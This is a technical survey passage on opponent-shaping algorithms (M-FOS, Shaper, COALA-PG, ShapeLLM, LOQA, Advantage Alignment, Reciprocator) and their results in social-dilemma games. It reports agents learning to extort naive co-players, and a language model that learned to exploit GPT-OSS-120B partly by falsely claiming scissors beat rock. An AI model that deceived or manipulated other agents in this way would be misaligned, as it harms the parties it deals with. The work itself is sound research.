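| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
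| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm, but with PPO it only matched LOLA's score. The genetic algorithm's result shows that a strategy for exploiting LOLA exists, but an agent trained by policy gradients may not find it. The main reported scores did not all come from the same optimiser.

In Chicken, M-FOS scored −0.94 against LOLA's 0.87. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update, and M-FOS had to start from a random policy, so it lost before it could influence LOLA. When M-FOS could also learn its starting policy, it scored 0.5 against LOLA's −1.5.

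The Coin Game is a harder test because M-FOS observes only the effects of its co-player's actions, not the co-player's parameters. Lu and colleagues split the agent into a meta-policy, which processes the last episode's trajectories and outputs a vector, and a second network, which takes this vector as input and plays the next episode. When M-FOS, trained with PPO, played a naive PPO agent, it scored 44.26 and the naive agent scored −24.62. Two naive agents playing each other scored 4.25 each.

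### One network for history and context

The division into two networks turned out to be unnecessary. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two things a learning-aware agent has to remember. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which an agent needs for strategies such as tit-for-tat. Context is what happened in earlier episodes of the same meta-episode. It shows how the co-player has been learning, such as how quickly the co-player started to cooperate after the agent returned a favour.

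Shaper uses a single recurrent network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next and resets it only after the whole meta-episode. The network chooses ordinary game actions, so it doesn't need separate moves in a meta-game. Its weights stay fixed throughout the meta-episode, so any adaptation to the co-player happens in its memory.

Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, a method that plays one fixed, memoryless policy throughout the meta-episode. The co-player was always a naive learner, and its score comes second in each cell. Scores are per step in the two matrix games and per episode in "IPD in the Matrix", a grid game in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two players interact, each cooperates with a probability set by the mix of coins it holds.

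| Agent | Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Iterated matching pennies | IPD in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 16.2, 24.4 |
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |

The need for memory is clearest in matching pennies, where a fixed policy cannot gain anything because the co-player can learn to choose at random. In the grid game, Shaper exploited its co-player far less than in the matrix game, and both players earned about four times as much as two naive learners. Shaper collected almost all the coins early in the meta-episode, especially the "defect" coins. This left new co-players with mostly "cooperate" coins, which earned them some reward and which they learned to prefer. An agent can therefore influence what a co-player learns by limiting what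 it gets to try, without rewarding or punishing it.

This can also produce misleading scores. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that an experienced agent could pick up every coin before a beginner reached it, so the beginner never learned. They recommend checking that co-players can still learn against an ordinary trained agent. They found that the Good Shepherd, which has no memory, did slightly better than Shaper in the Coin Game (5.44 against 4.63). The positions of players and coins often reveal who has just defected, so the game hardly tests memory. Success in the Coin Game is therefore weaker evidence for M-FOS than it first appears.

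Two further experiments tested the role of context. In one, the naive learner stopped learning after two episodes, so the best plan from then on was to stop shaping it and exploit its final policy. Shaper scored −0.8 per step, while a version without context scored −1.25. In the other, Khan and colleagues reset the network's memory between episodes of matching pennies. With episodes of two rounds, the score fell from 0.5 to 0, but with 100 rounds it stayed at 0.5, because a long episode by itself reveals enough about the co-player's current policy.

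Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies rather than policy gradients. This method adds random noise to the network's weights, plays whole meta-episodes with each altered version, and moves the weights towards the versions that earned more reward. It scores each version on the whole meta-episode, without working out which action caused which reward. In the grid game, M-FOS scored 15.5 when trained this way but only 7.4 with PPO. Evolution strategies become less suitable as networks grow, because one score per meta-episode gives little information about millions of weights. Policy gradients use the rewards in more detail, but this only helps if they assign credit correctly.

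### Crediting an action across the minibatch

If a co-player updates after a single game, assigning credit is simple. The policy gradient has the same form as before, except that the sum of later rewards runs to the end of the meta-episode. But most learners update from a minibatch, so most of an action's effect appears in other games, as in the earlier example with ten parallel episodes.

Suppose a learning-aware agent plays 100 games in parallel with the same naive learner, and in one of them it takes an action that lowers its return in that episode by 1. The co-player learns from all 100 games, and this action makes it behave a little better in the next episode, which adds 0.04 to the agent's return in each of the 100 new games. The agent loses 1 and gains 4, a net gain of 3, or 0.03 per parallel game. But if the agent estimates the action's value using only the sequence of episodes in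 which it took the action, the estimate includes the loss of 1 but a gain of only 0.04, for a total of −0.96.

Lengthening the meta-episode corrects this only slowly. If the co-player's improvement lasted for 20 more episodes instead of one, credit along the single sequence would still be −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, although the agent's actual total gain would be 79.

Meulemans and colleagues derive the correct rule, called co-agent learning-aware policy gradients (COALA-PG). They treat the N parallel games as one environment, whose hidden state consists of the N games in progress and the co-player's parameters. At the end of each episode, this environment updates the co-player from the whole minibatch and resets the games. The agent's objective $\bar J$ is its expected total reward over the meta-episode, averaged over the N games. The same policy acts in each game, using only the observations from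 that game's sequence of episodes. An agent trained this way can therefore play a single game against another learning-aware agent.

The derivation begins with the ordinary policy gradient for this large environment. It credits each action with the average reward in all N games from that step to the end of the meta-episode. Until the co-player next updates, however, an action in one game cannot affect the other games. Their rewards for the rest of the current episode add noise but have no effect on average, so Meulemans and colleagues drop them. The result is their Theorem 3.1:

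$$\nabla_\theta\bar J=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{MT}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^i_l\mid h^i_l)\left(\frac1N\sum_{l'=l}^{m_lT}r^i_{l'}+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{l'=m_lT+1}^{MT}r^j_{l'}\right)\right]$$

$a^i_l$ is the action in game i at step l, counted from the start of the meta-episode, and $h^i_l$ is everything the agent has observed in that game's sequence so far. Each episode lasts T steps, and $m_l$ is the number of the episode that contains step l. The left-hand sum inside the large brackets contains the remaining rewards in the current episode of the same game, divided by N. The right-hand sum contains the rewards from all later episodes, averaged over all N games.

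This differs in three ways from applying a policy gradient to each sequence separately:

- Rewards from later episodes are an average over the whole minibatch, because the co-player's update affects every game in it.
- Rewards from the current episode count only 1/N as much, because they occur in only one of the N games.
- The contributions of the N games are added up, not averaged. Each action's influence on the co-player shrinks as N grows, so averaging would make the learning signal vanish in large minibatches.

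In the example, COALA-PG credits the action with −1/100 + 0.04 = +0.03. If the agent takes the same action in all 100 games, the credits add up to 3, which equals its gain per game (−1 + 100 × 0.04).

The M-FOS rule averages the later rewards in the same way but does not divide the current episode's rewards by N. It gives the action a credit of −1 + 0.04 = −0.96, the same as the version that ignores the minibatch.

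| Rule | Current episode | Next episode | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| M-FOS | −1 | +0.04 | −0.96 |
| Each sequence separately | −1 | +0.04 | −0.96 |

Meulemans and colleagues mostly write that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode, but in their discussion of the prisoner's dilemma results they write the opposite, that it gives too much weight to the future. The formula in their appendix, which they reconstructed from Lu and colleagues' code, confirms the first description, with M-FOS overweighting the current episode by a factor of N. Their measurements also support it, since later episodes contribute very little to the gradient under the M-FOS rule.

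### Why the gradient stays noisy

COALA-PG gives the right credit on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the returns of the later games vary with a standard deviation of 3 for reasons unrelated to the action. The average of 100 such returns then has a standard deviation of 0.3, ten times the action's credit of 0.03.

A larger minibatch hardly helps here, although it would reduce this noise in ordinary reinforcement learning. Playing four times as many games halves the noise in the average return, but it also cuts each action's effect on the co-player to a quarter. Adding up four times as many contributions then returns both the signal and the noise to their original size. To get a better estimate, the agent needs more independent meta-episodes with separate co-players. Meulemans and colleagues use 128 at a time in the prisoner's dilemma and 512 in CleanUp-lite, their simplified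 two-player version of CleanUp.

A good baseline also matters, because without one the agent multiplies its whole expected return by the randomness of its actions in every game. Meulemans and colleagues train an ordinary critic on the undivided rewards of each sequence and apply the factor of 1/N when they calculate the advantages. A critic trained to predict the credit in the theorem would barely respond to the current episode's rewards in large minibatches, because that target divides them by N. The ordinary critic also works against learning-aware co-players. These co-players do not update during the meta-episode, so the parallel games are independent and the standard policy gradient is correct.

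COALA-PG estimates nearly the same quantity as LOLA in the special case where the agent remembers only the current episode and the naive learners start from the co-players' current parameters. Its gradient then tracks the agent's returns through a series of co-player updates, much as LOLA-DiCE's does. LOLA-DiCE differentiates through a model of those updates, while COALA-PG compares what happened after different random actions. LOLA-DiCE gets more information from each sample when its model is accurate, but errors in the model bias its gradient. COALA-PG avoids this bias because it doesn't use such a model, but it needs more samples.

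### COALA-PG in the prisoner's dilemma and CleanUp

Meulemans and colleagues tested the rule on an iterated prisoner's dilemma with 10 rounds per episode, 20 episodes per meta-episode and 16 parallel games. The agents used recurrent networks that kept a memory of the whole meta-episode. The rule was compared with M-FOS and a "batch-unaware" policy gradient, which treats each sequence separately. All the methods used the same network, so they differed mainly in how they assigned credit.

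Against only naive learners, COALA-PG agents learned to extort and earned considerably more than the others. They kept the naive learner's defection rate low early in the meta-episode and exploited the learner towards the end, as in A's plan for the two-round game. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the beginning. The batch-unaware version gave the same result as M-FOS, as expected from the identical credits in the example.

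In a second experiment, each agent met naive learners 75% of the time and other learning-aware agents the rest of the time, without being told which was which. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other while extorting naive learners, but agents trained with either of the other two rules learned to defect against each other. COALA-PG agents that trained only with each other also defected, so the naive learners were necessary for this cooperation.

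Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS agents cooperate, but they calculated returns exactly for memory-one policies, where the sampling problem does not arise, so the defection under the M-FOS rule does not contradict their finding. Agents trained with the biased rule can still cooperate with some partners. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent together, along with naive learners, the two agents each averaged about 0.85 per round, close to the 1 that mutual cooperation earns.

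In CleanUp-lite, two agents move around a grid of 20 squares with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. At each step, dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35 if there is room, and no apples grow when the river has three or more patches of dirt. An agent can zap a co-player up to two squares away, with a 90% chance of freezing it for five steps.

COALA-PG agents again earned more than agents trained with the other methods. When COALA-PG agents trained only with naive learners, they got the naive learners to zap less and do most of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other methods, because there was less pollution and more fruit. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and zapped even less.

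These results come from five runs per method. In the mixed groups, naive learners would have taken too long to learn CleanUp-lite from scratch, so they started each meta-episode as copies of the current learning-aware agents and then learned naively for five episodes. The learning-aware agents therefore learned to influence co-players that already played well, and the results may not carry over to untrained co-players.

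### Shaping language model agents through text

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Most language models are transformers, which, unlike recurrent networks, cannot carry an internal memory from one episode to the next, so ShapeLLM puts both history and context into the prompt. The prompt contains the rules of the game, both players' last actions, and a count of how often each outcome has occurred since the meta-episode began, for example CC 1, CD 1, DC 2 and DD 3. Counts keep the prompt short however long the game lasts, but they leave out the order of events, so the agent has to use the growth of the counts to infer how its co-player is changing.

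Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, the small model used for the naive learners described earlier. Each meta-episode had five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games in parallel. The shaper updated only at the end of each meta-episode. The table gives average rewards per round after training, on the payoff scales listed for Garcia Segura and colleagues in the background section.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its co-player |
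|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, naive learners averaged 2 because in each run one player swerved and earned 1 while the other earned 3. The shaper always reached the outcome it preferred. In Stag Hunt, both players benefited because the shaper consistently led its co-player to hunt stag, whereas naive learners settled on hunting hare in 90% of runs. Garcia Segura and colleagues also raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6. The shaper then brought about mutual cooperation, and its co-player, whose payoffs had not changed, earned 2.86 instead of 1.

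The prisoner's dilemma score is extreme because the co-player ended up cooperating almost all the time with an agent that almost always defected, although the co-player could have earned about 1 per round by defecting too. The policy gradient likely explains why it kept cooperating. In the one-round game, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cooperating, so it is close to zero for a learner that cooperates nearly every time and rarely tries defecting. The shaper started out fairly cooperative, then reduced its cooperation in stages while its co-player kept cooperating. A co-player that explored more might learn to defect, but the experiments did not vary exploration.

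The shaper also has more information than its co-player, so Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether this alone explains its advantage. They gave one of two naive learners the outcome counts for the current episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed player won 80% of runs, but it lost every run when the letters for its co-player's actions changed. Its advantage had come from the model's initial bias toward certain letters. The shaper won against the same co-player with either set of letters.

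The shaper was difficult to train because its critic had to predict rewards over 100 rounds instead of 20, and the critic's early errors were so large that they dominated the updates. Some agents learned to give illegal answers because this made future rewards easier to predict. Garcia Segura and colleagues solved this by greatly reducing the weight of the critic's errors, and they adjusted the learning rate and other settings from game to game.

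All of these results come from one small model that answered with a single token in games with two actions. The agents could not negotiate, make promises or explain a punishment, any of which could make shaping easier or help a co-player recognise it. Credit assignment was also easier than it would be in large-scale training, where the minibatches are usually much larger than the five games used here and dilute an action's effect far more.

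### The cost in samples, time and co-players

In the meta-game, one step is a complete episode and the state includes every player's policy, so the number of possible states grows very quickly. Rounding each of the five probabilities in a memory-one policy to ten levels gives each player 100,000 possible policies, and two players ten billion combinations. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) studies a simplified version of M-FOS that uses this kind of rounding. It proves that this version can find a nearly optimal policy with a number of samples exponential in the size of the original game's state and action spaces. In experiments on matching pennies, the number of samples needed also grew exponentially. The proof gives an upper bound for a method that treats every combination separately. Neural networks can generalise between similar policies and may need far fewer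 samples, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for them.

The published training settings give a more practical idea of the cost:

| Experiment | Episodes per meta-episode | Steps per episode | Parallel games |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, Coin Game | 16 | 16 | 512 |
| COALA-PG, prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| COALA-PG, CleanUp-lite with naive learners | 100 | 64 | 32 |
| COALA-PG, CleanUp-lite in mixed groups | 5 | 64 | 64 |
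| ShapeLLM | 5 | 20 | 5 |

With 128 meta-episodes per update and 3,000 updates, a COALA-PG agent played about 1.2 billion rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. By the same calculation, each CleanUp-lite experiment, on a grid of 20 squares, took more than 300 billion steps per agent. Training for this many steps is feasible only in a very fast simulator.

The meta-episode must be long enough for the co-player's behaviour to change noticeably and for the agent to benefit. But longer meta-episodes add more unrelated rewards to each action's credit and allow fewer updates for the same amount of play. If the length is fixed, the agent also learns to exploit its co-player when the end is near. When real interactions continue beyond the length used in training, the agent may then start exploiting a co-player that still has plenty of time to react. Ending meta-episodes at random would remove the fixed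 deadline, but the agent would need to learn from meta-episodes of very different lengths.

The agent also needs co-players that learn while it trains, and methods that restart them need a new set for every meta-episode. A designer can create these co-players in simulation, but cannot reset a human or another company's system thousands of times. In practice, the agent has to train with substitutes and then face co-players that may learn differently. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that this can greatly reduce the agent's reward. In IPD in the Matrix, a Shaper agent trained with naive learners earned 22.4 per episode against a new naive learner, but only 7.3 against an M-FOS agent.

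## Predicting the other agent's learning from its value estimates

Reinforcement learners generally come to choose an action more often if they estimate that it leads to higher returns, and those estimates depend on how other agents respond to the action. An agent can therefore influence what a co-player learns by making some of the co-player's actions lead to higher returns than others. It can use current value estimates to predict the direction in which the co-player's policy will change, without simulating the next update or waiting for it.

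In the two-round game, B's return is 2k − 1 if it helps in round 1 and 0 if it doesn't, where k is the probability that A reciprocates. Suppose B chooses by a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. B then helps with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(1−2k)), so A can treat p as a function of its own k. At k = 0.5, p is also 0.5. Raising k from there directly lowers A's return by 0.5 per unit of k, but it also raises p, which adds 0.75. The net effect is a gain of 0.25 per unit, so A does better by reciprocating more often.

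A did not need B's step size for this calculation, but it had to assume how strongly B responds to differences in value. An inverse temperature β, which multiplies the values inside the exponential, sets this strength. With β = 1, A's best k is about 0.72, which earns A 0.78 per episode and B 0.27. If β is very large, A's best k is just above ½, where B gains almost nothing from helping.

### LOQA: a softmax model of the co-player

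Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, turned this idea into an algorithm for neural networks, whose full name is Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness. A LOQA agent models its co-player's policy as

$$\hat\pi^B(b_t\mid s_t)=\frac{\exp\hat Q^B(s_t,b_t)}{\exp\hat Q^B(s_t,b_t)+\sum_{b'\neq b_t}\exp Q^B(s_t,b')}$$

Here $b_t$ is the action B took, and $\hat Q^B(s_t,b_t)$ is the return B received after it in the sampled episode. For the actions B did not take, the agent uses a critic's estimates, $Q^B$. The sampled return depends on what A did later in the episode, so A can differentiate it with respect to its own parameters. This adds a second term to A's policy gradient:

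$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{Adv}^A_t\,\nabla_{\theta^A}\Big(\log\pi^A(a_t\mid s_t)+\log\hat\pi^B(b_t\mid s_t)\Big)\right]$$

$\mathrm{Adv}^A_t$ is A's advantage at step t, which depends on both players' actions. In an ordinary policy gradient, the second logarithm contributes nothing to the gradient because B's policy has its own parameters. In LOQA, this term changes A's later behaviour so that B earns more after taking actions that were good for A and less after bad ones.

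The critic's estimates enter as constants, because the episode contains no evidence of how A's policy affects the value of actions B didn't take. Treating them as constants multiplies the second term by one minus the modelled probability of B's action. In the two-round game with p and k at 0.5, this cuts the benefit of reciprocating from 0.75 to 0.375, which is less than the reward B directly gives up by reciprocating. LOQA agents can still learn to reciprocate in longer games. In a 50-round iterated prisoner's dilemma, they learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one GPU.

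Aghajohari and colleagues also tested LOQA in the Coin Game on a three-by-three grid. Two LOQA agents averaged a reward of about 0.3, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, LOQA scored −0.05 and POLA −0.03. LOQA took two hours to train, compared with eight for POLA. An appendix lists 15 minutes for LOQA, with a different batch size and discount factor, so the exact speed-up is uncertain. LOQA should still take less compute than POLA, since it reuses the episodes it has already played and needs no second derivatives.

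The difference was larger on bigger grids, where an agent needs more moves to retaliate. To pass the strictest test, agents had to earn a high return with each other and lose little to a constant defector. All three LOQA runs passed on grids up to six by six, and two of three passed at seven by seven. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any grid above three by three. Aghajohari and colleagues ran POLA and M-FOS with the settings their developers had published for the small grid, and set the strictest threshold with LOQA's high returns in mind. The experiment therefore shows that LOQA performs better on larger grids than POLA and M-FOS do when they aren't tuned for those grids.

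LOQA agents train against copies of themselves, including older copies from a buffer that holds up to 10,000. Removing either the self-play or the buffer made the agents somewhat less cooperative with each other and easier to exploit. Long training can also damage a good policy, because once both agents always cooperate, the episodes contain no defections to respond to and the agents become less likely to retaliate.

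### Advantage Alignment: multiplying two advantages

LOQA still has to differentiate through a model of the co-player's policy. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduced the second term to a product of numbers that an actor-critic method can already calculate.

The logarithm of a softmax probability is β times the action's value, minus the logarithm of the normalising sum. That sum is the same for all of B's actions, and A's advantage averages zero, so on average the sum contributes nothing. This leaves $\beta\,\mathrm{Adv}^A_l\,\nabla_{\theta^A}Q^B(s_l,b_l)$ for every step l. A can raise the value of B's action at step l by later choosing actions that have a positive advantage for B. By the policy gradient formula, the gradient of $Q^B$ is therefore a discounted sum of $\mathrm{Adv}^B_t\,\nabla_{\theta^A}\log\pi^A(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the later steps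 t. Collecting everything that multiplies the gradient for A's action at step t gives a modified advantage:

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{*}_t=\mathrm{Adv}^A_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{l<t}\gamma^{\,t-l}\,\mathrm{Adv}^A_l\right)\mathrm{Adv}^B_t$$

The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for A so far. If it has gone well, the extra term makes A more likely to repeat actions that benefit B and less likely to repeat actions that harm B. If it has gone badly, the term has the opposite effect.

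A small extension of the two-round game shows all four cases. Suppose A can now help in round 2 whatever B did, and every choice to help has a probability of ½. A's advantage after round 1 is +1 if B helped and −1 if it didn't. In round 2, helping has an advantage of −0.5 for A and +1 for B, and refusing has +0.5 for A and −1 for B. With β = 1 and no discounting, the modified advantages are:

| B in round 1 | A in round 2 | A's own advantage | Extra term | Modified advantage |
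|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | −0.5 | (+1) × (+1) = +1 | +0.5 |
| Helps | Refuses | +0.5 | (+1) × (−1) = −1 | −0.5 |
| Refuses | Helps | −0.5 | (−1) × (+1) = −1 | −1.5 |
| Refuses | Refuses | +0.5 | (−1) × (−1) = +1 | +1.5 |

A's own advantage favours refusing in every case. The modified advantage favours copying what B did, as in tit-for-tat.

Proximal Advantage Alignment applies the formula to PPO by replacing the advantage in the policy update with the modified one. The rest of the update is standard PPO, which multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one and clips this ratio to limit the size of an update. The agent also needs a critic trained on the co-player's rewards. With several co-players, the formula uses the sum of their current advantages.

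Several details of the published theory need care:

- **Discounting.** The discounting of past advantages does not follow from the derivation, in which all earlier steps count equally. In their own implementation, Duque and colleagues add up past advantages without discounting and divide by the number of steps, which they found works better.
- **Responsibility.** A's past advantages measure how well things went for A, even if A itself was the cause. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where both players choose at random, A's advantage is +0.5 after mutual cooperation and +1.5 after defecting against a cooperator. The extra term therefore pushes A to benefit B more strongly after exploiting it.
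- **The link to LOLA.** Duque and colleagues present a proof that LOLA multiplies advantages implicitly. But the proof expands the anticipation term, which LOLA drops, instead of the shaping term. Their matching result for LOQA is sound, since the two methods' extra terms differ only by LOQA's factor of one minus the modelled probability.
- **Equilibria.** Another theorem states that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. This holds when the players act deterministically, because the actions they take then have zero advantage. If they randomise, one player's action can still change the other's return. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term cannot move agents away from it without exploration.

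### From the Coin Game to seven players

Advantage Alignment agents learned a policy resembling tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) did not reproduce this result using a port of the released code, which was written for other games. In the Coin Game, Duque and colleagues compared ten trained agents of each type over 50 episodes of 16 steps. Advantage Alignment performed much like LOQA, cooperating with itself and with unconditional cooperators without being exploited by constant defectors. Training took 30 minutes on one GPU.

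Advantage Alignment also works with continuous actions, which LOQA's softmax cannot handle because the normalising sum becomes an intractable integral. Duque and colleagues tested this in a negotiation game where each item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. Both players ask for an amount of each item between 0 and 5. A player who asks for x of an item it values at v earns xv divided by the total asked for or by 5, whichever is larger. Each player has an incentive to ask for everything, but two players who do so average 1.5 per item. Two players who ask for 5 of what they value more and 1 of the rest average about 2.2.

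PPO agents learned to ask for everything. PPO agents that received the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other but did not retaliate against greedy agents. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted constant defectors. Training was unstable, so Duque and colleagues used the checkpoint with the best return instead of the final one.

The largest test of Advantage Alignment was Commons Harvest Open, a game from the Melting Pot multi-agent collection. Seven agents collect apples from six bushes, each seeing only its surroundings, as pixels. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a bush picked bare never recovers. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a strong exploiting agent scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63, and none of the other methods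 averaged more than 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, as the benchmark's contest rules allow, so they don't show how reliable training is.

The weight β determined what the agents learned. At β = 0.5, agents in most runs ate apples as fast as possible. At β = 1, which gave the best score, each agent guarded a bush and zapped anyone who came near. At β = 2, agents moved between bushes and left some apples on each. The group earned the most when every agent did this, but greedy agents could exploit it. Defending territory therefore scored higher on the benchmark than the most cooperative policy.

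### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, asked whether language models avoid mutual defection because they have already learned human social norms. They used three ten-round games, starting with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and its actions relabelled A and B. In Split No-Comm, players propose how to divide items without communicating, and each item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player. In Trust-and-Split, players exchange messages before dividing coins. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 instead of 1 to the player with the winning hand, so a player can gain by lying about its hand.

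The standard method was a multi-agent form of GRPO, which calculates an advantage by comparing an episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. These episodes shared the same random seed, so differences in return came from the players' choices and not from the hands or item values. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all learned to play greedily in all three games, though some Qwen models cooperated for a while first. In Trust-and-Split, models told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

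Piche and colleagues then kept this way of calculating advantages and added the Advantage Alignment term. In half of the games, they also replaced the current co-player with an earlier version of the agent. The table shows average rewards per round for Qwen-2.5-7B over eight training runs, with the first-named agent's reward first.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
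| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The cooperators and defectors in Split No-Comm were fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split they were models trained with GRPO, the cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards and the defectors on their own rewards. Advantage Alignment agents lost little to defectors and took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. When paired with each other, they earned about 86% of the maximum in Split No-Comm. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned what defectors earn, the other six averaged about 46, close to the 49.9 that trained cooperators earned together.

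In separate tests with three runs each, removing the Advantage Alignment term led to greedy play in every game. Without earlier versions of the agent as co-players, the average in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83. Without the shared random seeds, the average in Trust-and-Split fell from 41 to 27. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games.

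Piche and colleagues also froze a trained agent and used GRPO to train a new model against it. The new model learned to cooperate because it could not earn more by exploiting the frozen agent. When they replaced the frozen agent with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the new model learned to exploit it after about 50 training steps, in part by claiming that scissors beat rock. The trained agent kept reciprocating without further learning, unlike the shaper of Garcia Segura and colleagues, which adjusts to outcomes from a series of co-player updates.

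The method still needs tuning. If β is too small, agents become greedy. If it is too large, they can increase the extra term by making their own past advantages negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. All three runs of Olmo3 7B with the Qwen settings broke down, producing malformed answers after roughly 400 steps.

### Companies and investors in a climate simulation

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation with five companies and three investors by default. Over 100 simulated years, investors decide which companies to fund, and companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk. Any company's spending on this lowers the risk for everyone.

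The simulation's original settings created little conflict between private and collective interests. Even investors with an extreme preference for environmentally responsible companies barely changed the outcome. Duque and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version, a conflict appears when spending is effective enough to benefit the group but not the company that pays. To create this conflict in the full simulation, they made spending 70 times as effective.

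Under these conditions, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than any version of PPO, including those that rewarded investors for supporting responsible companies. It also did better than PPO and MAPPO agents that received the sum of all rewards. Those agents failed to find the best solution with more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment consistently found it in groups of up to ten agents.

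However, PPO agents without incentives spent too much and at the wrong times, whereas in a typical social dilemma they would leave the spending to others. Advantage Alignment agents reduced the risk just as much while spending less, because they invested when the risk was rising and shared the cost. They also trained in self-play, with one network for all companies and another for all investors, which may make coordination easier. The PPO agents did not, because self-play made them worse. The result is therefore stronger evidence of better coordination than of shaping.

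The analysis also suggests another reason why Advantage Alignment leads to cooperation. With a perfect critic, A's accumulated past advantages average zero. But a critic lags behind an improving policy, so it underestimates returns and gives the past advantages a positive average, b. The modified advantage then contains $\beta\gamma b\,\mathrm{Adv}^B_t$, which rewards A for benefiting B whatever B has done. When $\beta\gamma b = 1$, adding this term to A's own advantage is equivalent to training on summed rewards. The bias fades as the critic catches up. Some early cooperation may therefore come from an estimation error that makes agents temporarily altruistic, and a more accurate critic could remove this effect.

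### The Reciprocator: reciprocity as a reward

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) changes an agent's reward rather than the advantage formula. The agent, called a Reciprocator, receives the game's rewards plus an extra reward for treating its co-player as the co-player has treated it. It learns by ordinary PPO or gradient steps.

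The first step is to measure how much one player's action helps or harms the other. The influence of B on A is A's expected return given what both players did, minus the average over the actions B might have taken instead:

$$I_{B\to A}=Q^A(s,a,b)-\sum_{b'}\pi^B(b'\mid s)\,Q^A(s,a,b')$$

COMA makes the same comparison to measure how an agent's action affects the team's return. The Reciprocator keeps a running balance of B's influence on A minus A's influence on B. Its extra reward at each step is the previous balance multiplied by its current influence on B:

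$$\mathrm{balance}_t=\mathrm{balance}_{t-1}+I_{B\to A}-I_{A\to B},\qquad r^{\text{extra}}_t=\mathrm{balance}_{t-1}\times I_{A\to B}$$

In the extended two-round game, the balance is +1 after B helps. A then gets an extra +1 for helping in return, or −1 for refusing. These are the same numbers as in Advantage Alignment, but here they enter A's reward within the episode, so trajectory-based credit assignment can use them. Helping in return brings the balance back to zero, which prevents endless reward or punishment for one action.

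In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 per step against a naive learner, which averaged −1.06. Both scores are close to the −1 of mutual cooperation. M-FOS scored −0.65 against a naive learner's −1.88, but only −0.98 against a Reciprocator's −1.06. In the Coin Game, a naive learner picked up more coins of its own colour when playing with a Reciprocator than with M-FOS. Without self-play, two Reciprocators averaged a combined reward of about 8 per 32 steps.

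In the sampled version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator alternated between cooperating with a naive learner and exploiting it. Zhou and colleagues explain that once the naive learner almost always cooperates, its actions hardly differ from its average behaviour, so its measured influence falls towards zero. The game's own reward then leads the Reciprocator to defect until the naive learner starts retaliating. LOQA stops retaliating after long cooperation for a similar reason, since a co-player that always does the same thing provides no contrast to learn from.

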